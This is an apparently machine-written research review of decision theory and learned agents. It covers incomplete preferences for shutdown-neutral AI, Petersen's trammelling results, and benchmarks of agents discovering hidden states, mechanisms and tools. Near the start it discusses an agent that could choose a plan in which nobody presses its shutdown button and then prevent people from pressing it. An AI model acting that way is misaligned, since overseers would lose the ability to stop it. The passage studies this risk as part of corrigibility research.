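Discoveries can also affect which choices an agent's preferences allow, especially if those preferences are incomplete. Suppose an agent has no preference between A and B. If it is indifferent, it should prefer A+, a slightly improved version of A, to B. If its preferences are incomplete, it may prefer A+ to A but still have no preference between A+ and B. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed building AI agents with incomplete preferences of this kind, so that they have no preference about when people shut them down.

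The alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell argued that such agents can do badly by their own standards. Suppose an agent has A and can swap it for B, then swap B for A+, which it prefers to A. If it accepts only swaps for something it prefers, it will refuse the first swap and never get A+.

Petersen proposed a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality, which avoids this by comparing whole plans. The agent lists the outcomes it can reach, in this case A, B and A+. It rules out A because A+ is better, and may aim for either B or A+. If the second swap offers A−, a worse version of A, the agent can still move to B but won't go on to A−, because it could have kept A. Petersen proved that an agent following this rule never chooses a plan it considers worse than another available plan, provided its preferences don't form a cycle.

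Wentworth objected that small decision trees make hidden assumptions about which trades can occur. Any trade that the tree leaves out has, in effect, a probability of zero. In a larger world with many possible trades, an agent might gain by committing in advance to swap A for B whenever it can, because a later swap to A+ is likely. Commitments like this could gradually fill the gaps in its preferences.

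Petersen replied that the results don't depend on the size of the tree, the number of options or the probabilities. They apply whenever some decision tree faithfully represents the agent's problem. The tree can include uncertain trades as chance events. If the second swap has a 50% chance of becoming available and the agent would accept it, swapping A for B is a gamble with equal chances of B and A+.

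This is a good answer to the objection about size. The tree must also represent the problem faithfully, which is harder because an agent can't include trades it has never thought of. Petersen therefore treated unawareness separately.

### Do past choices fill the gaps?

An agent's earlier choices might still restrict its later ones even if it avoids bad plans, until it behaves as if its preferences were complete. Petersen calls this "trammelling", and argues that it doesn't happen when the agent knows the decision tree or has probabilities for the tree's possible forms. For example, a mule that can't compare hay with water may walk towards the hay, and an observer can then predict that it will eat. But the mule was free to choose either at the start, and the observer can make this prediction only because the mule has already chosen.

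Wentworth objected that what matters for shutdown is how the agent behaves after it has chosen a plan. It might pick a plan in which nobody presses its shutdown button and then stop people from pressing it. Petersen answered that an agent with several acceptable plans sees no advantage in making one more likely than another. Thornley's proposal needs this property, but it also has rules to stop the agent from interfering with the button. Petersen's results therefore don't by themselves show that an agent would allow people to shut it down.

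The mule argument doesn't extend to unawareness, because an agent can't have planned for a branch it didn't represent. Suppose an agent chooses B over A+, although either was acceptable, and then discovers it can swap B for A. It has no preference between A and B, but taking A would leave it with something worse than the A+ it gave up. To avoid this, it has to keep B, so its earlier choice limits what it can choose now.

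Petersen proved three limits on this effect, for trees without chance events:

- If the tree grows but brings no new outcomes, there is no trammelling.
- If new outcomes do appear and preferences are transitive, the choice among the available outcomes stays open whenever the agent can't compare any two of them and no outcome is strictly better than any of them.
- If comparability is transitive too, the outcomes fall into classes, with comparisons possible only within a class. The number of outcomes among which the choice is guaranteed to stay open is then at least the number of classes.

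Preferences are transitive if an agent that prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. For the third limit, suppose an agent compares outcomes by the number of coins it collects, but only when they have the same shutdown time. If there are three possible shutdown times, the outcomes fall into three classes. No matter how the tree grows, the agent's preferences don't determine which of the three classes' best outcomes to choose.

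An unaware agent can still miss a better outcome. It might choose A over B and then learn that B would have led to A+. But an agent with complete preferences that was indifferent between A and B could make the same mistake, so Petersen attributes the mistake to the agent's ignorance rather than to gaps in its preferences.

The limits have not been proved for trees that combine unawareness with chance events. Petersen expected this combination to make little difference but did not analyse it. The proofs also assume that the agent has an explicit tree of outcomes, remembers what it has given up and applies the rule correctly. They do not show that a trained network contains such a tree, and researchers have not found one in the Sokoban network or in Leela's policy network. If a network doesn't keep track of the outcomes it has passed up, the proofs don't rule out that it will give up A+ for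 B and later accept A.

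## What do learned agents do when the world or the action set is partly hidden?

Proofs about unawareness show when an agent could find its missing options, but they don't show how trained agents perform in practice. Researchers have tested agents that can't see the whole state of the world, agents that don't know how some objects work, and agents that lack some useful actions.

### Remembering what is out of sight

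Suppose the 10 in the two-step tree is equally likely to lie behind L or R, and a lamp flashes on the correct side 80% of the time. One flash on the right makes R 80% likely. A second makes it 94% likely, but if the second flash is on the left, the chances are even again. The agent needn't remember every flash, because the probability of R depends only on *d*, the number of flashes on the right minus the number on the left:

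P(R) = 4ᵈ / (1 + 4ᵈ)

The probability that an agent should give each possible state, based on everything it has observed, is called a belief. A recurrent network can approximate a belief by carrying a list of numbers, its memory, from step to step:

new memory = f(old memory, new observation)

Lambrechts (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, found that as a recurrent network learned action values, its memory held more information about the correct belief over facts that mattered to the agent's choices, and less about irrelevant facts. Agents whose memories matched the belief better earned higher returns.

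Language models seem to do something similar without special training. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) used sequences from 40 random processes whose underlying states never appear in the text. Linear probes recovered the correct beliefs from the models' activations better than control probes did. But a model may not use a belief a probe can read. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026), a probe read the belief accurately from the small model OLMo-2-1B, yet replacing the activations did not change the model's predictions.

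### Foraging with a narrow view

Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, studied model-free agents in a much larger hidden world. Their environment, ForageWorld, is a grid of 96×96 squares, of which the agent sees only the 9×11 around it. It has to find cows to eat and lakes to drink from, sleep, and avoid predators. Cows run out where the agent has been eating, so it has to leave and come back later. Every episode has a new layout. The reward at each step is

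0.1 × [1 + sign(health − 5) + sign(food − 5) + sign(drink − 5) + sign(energy − 5)]

where 5 is half the maximum. The agent earns 0.5 while all four levels are above half, and 0.3 if one of them falls below.

The main agent had a recurrent memory of 512 numbers and trained for 3 billion steps. Early in training it mostly waited near its starting point, but it later learned to explore in widening loops and then return to useful places by direct routes. An agent without memory survived for much less time and got stuck in small loops, rather like the language models that went back and forth in a partly hidden grid.

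The researchers analysed 7,978 choices by five agents to find out what guided the returns. The agents preferred places they had visited recently and places where they had seen many cows, and they slightly avoided places where they had met predators. These and the other variables in the statistical model explained only a modest part of the choices (pseudo-R² = 0.12).

The researchers also trained linear decoders on the agent's memory to predict its position relative to its starting point. The decoders did better than chance for positions up to 50 to 100 steps in the past or future. However, these agents were also trained to predict their current position. Without that extra training goal, decoding fell to chance and the agents performed worse in large arenas.

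This is good evidence of memory but weaker evidence of planning. Stored values could also bring an agent back to a good place, and its path may be predictable even if it has no plan. The researchers didn't change the decoded information to see whether the agent would go somewhere else, as others have done with the Sokoban network.

### Looking ahead in text

Language-model agents can use an explicit world model when they see only part of their surroundings. In *Imagine-then-Plan* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a second language model predicts in words what each action would lead to, and the agent decides how many steps to look ahead. To train this decision, the researchers took expert actions and picked the number of steps *k* that maximised

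ln P(expert action | *k* imagined steps) − λ*k*

where λ is a penalty for each step. Suppose the agent gives the expert action a probability of 0.3 with no look-ahead, 0.6 with two steps and 0.65 with four. If λ is 0.1, the scores are −1.20, −0.71 and −0.83, so two steps is best.

On simulated household tasks, an untrained version using Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 35.7% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the best competing method. With training, the rates were 85.1% and 82.8%, so look-ahead helped much less once the agent had learned the tasks.

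### Experimenting on an unfamiliar world

An agent may see an object clearly and still not know what it does. For example, a robot that has never used glue can't predict whether lifting one block will lift the block next to it. In *EMPIRIC*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a robot agent that learns such mechanisms by experiment. A language model, Claude Opus 5, writes these mechanisms as code that extends a physics simulator, then plans with the extended simulator.

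The researchers gave EMPIRIC a great deal in advance:

- a physics engine that predicts how rigid objects move and collide;
- the geometry of the scene and the features of each object, such as its position;
- the amount of noise in its sensors;
- five ready-made skills, which were picking up, placing, pushing, moving and waiting.

In the glue task, two pairs of blocks can look identical when only one pair has bonded, so the agent has to work out what it can't see. EMPIRIC can write a program that counts how long the blocks have touched and joins them after a certain time. EMPIRIC then estimates that time by replaying its recorded actions in the simulator, and keeps a range of plausible values instead of a single number.

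To choose a plan, it simulates each candidate sequence of skills under many draws from this range. If a plan works in 17 of 20 draws, its estimated chance of success is 85%. The agent can also choose an experiment by how much it would reveal:

information = H(average of r) − average of H(r)

Here r is the predicted chance, under one draw, that a test such as "the blocks rise together" will come out true, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If half the draws give a 100% chance that the blocks will hold and half give a 0% chance, the experiment provides 1 bit of information. If every draw gives a 50% chance because the sensors are too noisy, it provides 0 bits, although the result is just as hard to predict.

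Liang and colleagues tested seven agents in five simulated settings, with five runs in each. A run counted as solved only if the agent completed every task, including a test task with a new arrangement.

| Agent | Runs solved, out of 25 |
|---|---|
| EMPIRIC | 25 |
| Same language model, no supplied simulator | 16 |
| Same, with the scene and physics engine but no modelling tools | 14 |
| Same, writing its own simulator from scratch | 16 |
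| Agent given the true mechanisms | 25 |
| EMPIRIC without its parameter-fitting tool | 20 |
| EMPIRIC without its support for uncertainty | 21 |

The last two agents struggled most in a task where releasing too many balloons could burst one against the ceiling. In tasks where mistakes mattered less, they sometimes needed fewer steps than the full system.

EMPIRIC saved physical steps by using more computation. Its median run took 424 simulator rollouts, 162 language-model turns and 107 minutes, compared with 115 turns and 64 minutes for the agent with no supplied simulator. In a single demonstration on a real robot, it learned how a fan's wind moved dominoes from two gusts. It then predicted that the fan alone couldn't push a heavy domino far enough, so it stood a lighter one upwind to knock the heavy one forward. The predicted slide was 10.1 cm, give or take 2.3 cm, and the measured slide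 was 9.9 cm.

EMPIRIC has a fixed set of five skills and discovers what they can achieve. For example, it can combine pushing and waiting in ways nobody showed it.

### A robot that has to find its own steps

Rong and colleagues studied a simulated humanoid robot that started with almost no useful actions. It had 20 joints and had to get from the centre of an arena to its edge, 5 metres away. Each action was a sequence of four poses lasting about half a second. With three positions for each of six leg joints, there are 3⁶ = 729 poses and 729⁴, or about 282 billion, actions. Testing them all at a million per second would take more than three days.

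The robot used the URMAX algorithm. The algorithm's "explore" action here meant testing a new sequence. A sequence counted as useful if it moved the robot without making it fall. Each search ran for 24 hours.

| Search | Possible actions | Useful actions found | Distance per action, best gait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tests, two positions per joint | 17 million | 131 | 4.3 cm |
| Random tests, three positions per joint | 282 billion | 89 | 6.8 cm |
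| Hints from a human expert | 6.6 trillion | 180 | 8.4 cm |

The finer set of poses allowed a better gait even though the robot found fewer useful actions. The expert suggested directions of movement, supplied a way to stand up, and pointed out that the mirror image of a useful action is often useful too. The robot did worse with bad hints than with random tests.

For comparison, a robot that tried random sequences of actions never got farther than 0.34 metres before falling. Another that repeated each useful action found one stable gait, but it was more than ten times slower than URMAX's best. The best gait overall walked backwards, which a designer might not have included among the options. Each search ran only once, so some of the differences in the table could be due to luck.

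### Choosing among unfamiliar tools

Sometimes an agent has to judge a list of new actions without further training. *Generalization to New Actions in Reinforcement Learning* (Jain, Szot and Lim, 2020) introduced a test of this called CREATE, in which the agent places tools in the path of a falling ball to guide it to a goal. Half the tools appear in training, a quarter are used for tuning, and the last quarter appear only in the final test.

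A network with one output per tool couldn't choose a new tool. The researchers therefore used a network to summarise each tool as a list of numbers, called an action embedding, based on recordings of a ball hitting it. The policy scores each tool from its embedding and the current state, so it can score any tool that has recordings.

Alchihabi, Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Zero-Shot Action Generalization with Limited Observations*, used 5, 7 and 9 recordings per tool, compared with 45 in earlier work. They also trained the policy on blends of embeddings so it would rely less on the exact tools it had seen. With 5 recordings, the ball reached the goal in 23% of attempts at the simplest task, compared with 3% and 5% for two earlier methods. Without the blends, the figure was 7%. In a task with obstacles, the new method never succeeded with 5 recordings and succeeded in 8% of attempts with 9.

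Agents can transfer some knowledge to new actions, but most attempts fail. The test also doesn't measure whether agents can discover new actions on their own, because the researchers supply both the list of tools and the recordings.

### Language models with unlabelled tools

A language model can often guess what a tool does from its name. *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) removed this help by giving 28 tools random names and hiding what information each one needs. The agent had to learn how the tools worked by trying them while completing five tasks in a row. Some versions swapped the tools' names between tasks, made working tools sometimes fail at random, or strictly limited the number of steps in certain tasks.

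| Model | Normal names | Scrambled names | Scrambled, names change places | Scrambled, all three difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 models | 93% | 32% | 23% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 90% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 90% | 25% |

These are the shares of 20 episodes in which the model completed all five tasks. The best models could learn what unlabelled tools do, but they used this knowledge inefficiently. Suppose tools A, B and C used to read files, list folders and test connections, respectively, and the agent finds that A now lists folders. That was B's function, so B should have a new one, and the agent can check B next. If B now tests connections, the agent can check C, which turns out to read files. Toh and colleagues found that agents didn't follow such chains. They kept retrying old guesses or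 searched through all the tools. More reasoning raised the success rate, but mainly by allowing a longer search.

*AgentGym2* (2026) also requires agents to discover tools by exploring and combine them for new tasks. Its tests across 27 domains were very hard for the models it evaluated.

### Deciding whether to build a tool

*Lomekwi* (Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu, 2026) tests whether language models build a tool without being asked. In its game, the agent has to open 9 to 11 locked doors. Examining a door produces a random key and a fragment of one of several types. The agent can keep examining doors until it has every key, or combine the right two types of fragment into a machine that makes whichever key it needs. With 10 doors, collecting keys by hand takes about 39 actions on average, and the agent is allowed 47.

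The researchers split the probability of success S into parts:

S = C × R × E + G

C is the probability that the agent holds the right fragments at the same time, R is the probability that it then builds the machine, and E is the probability that it wins once it has built the machine. G is the probability that it wins without building the machine. Suppose one model has C = 0.9, R = 0.5, E = 0.8 and G = 0.2, and another has C = 0.9, R = 0.2, E = 0.9 and G = 0.5. The second model wins more often (66% of the time against 56%) but builds the machine far less often (18% against 45%).

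The real results, from 180 games per model, had a similar pattern. Larger models generally won more, but Claude Opus 4.8 built the machine less often than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model built it less often than a 4-billion-parameter one. The difference came from R (recognition). A model with a low R may still have noticed the machine and decided against building it, because collecting keys by hand is the better strategy in some versions of the game.

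### Four reasons for missing a good option

Suppose an agent with command-line access could write a short program to send an email, but reports that it can't send one. It may never have thought of writing the program. It may have thought of it but wrongly assumed that the network blocks outgoing mail. It may have expected the program to work but underestimated how much the user would value the result. Or it may have judged the program to be the best option and done something else anyway.

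| Failure | Measurement that would identify it | Change that should correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Never represented | The option is missing from the action list, or from a large sample of the agent's proposals | Mention the option without recommending it |
| Judged infeasible | The agent predicts that the attempt will fail, but a forced attempt works | Show the agent that it works |
| Value misjudged | The agent's estimate of the return differs from the average over forced attempts | Give the agent the correct return |
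| Judged best but not taken | The agent's own estimates rank the option first when it chooses something else | Have a simple rule pick the option with the highest estimate |

Checking for these failures in the order of the table makes sense because an agent can't misjudge an option it doesn't represent. It is easy to establish that an option is missing when a network has a fixed set of outputs, but with a language model one can only sample. If an option appears in none of 1,000 independent proposals, the model probably proposes it less than about 0.3% of the time, though a different prompt might still bring it up.

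Mentioning the option is a better test, but the mention can act as advice, as the sentences inserted into GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning did. A fair test would also mention a useless option in the same neutral words. If the agent takes both equally often, it is just following suggestions.

Okcu and colleagues asked GPT-OSS-20B separate questions about its grid, including whether each move would hit a wall. In three collisions they describe, the model correctly reported the wall and walked into it anyway, so its reports show no mistake about which moves were possible. They also tracked its preferred move during reasoning. In 66 of 161 switches from a good move to a bad one, all six of its reports about the current state stayed correct.

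It is harder to tell whether an agent misjudged the values of its actions or failed to act on good estimates. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 60% chance that it is in state X and a 40% chance that it is in Y. Action *a* is worth 10 in X and 0 in Y, and *b* is worth 4 in X and 8 in Y. The expected value is 6 for *a* and 5.6 for *b*, so an agent that takes *b* loses 0.4 by its own estimates. Okcu and colleagues call this loss the belief–action gap. An agent that knew the state would take *a* in X and *b* in Y, and could expect 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2. Not knowing the state therefore lowers the expected value by 3.2, even for an agent that chooses perfectly.

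Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to choose immediately and 0.268 after it had reasoned. The estimated loss from not knowing the state rose from 0.214 to 0.314. This suggests that reasoning helped the model act on what it already knew rather than learn more about where it was.

However, the researchers inferred the model's values from its choices, and the inferred values predicted only 29.2% of its moves in new states before reasoning and 45.2% after. Guessing among the four moves would get 25%. Some of the gap may come from wrong estimates of what the model values. Rankings from a probe trained on correct answers have a related weakness. An estimate that the agent itself produces would be better evidence, provided that changing it also changes the agent's choice.

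Most tests of tool use can't make all these distinctions. *ToolFailBench* (2026) separates some of them with 1,000 tasks in fields such as medicine and law. In the tasks that need a tool, the tool returns a different value from the one a model has probably memorized. A model that calls the tool but answers with the memorized value has ignored the result. If the model never calls the tool, the cause could be any of the four failures, and identifying it would require further tests like those in the table.
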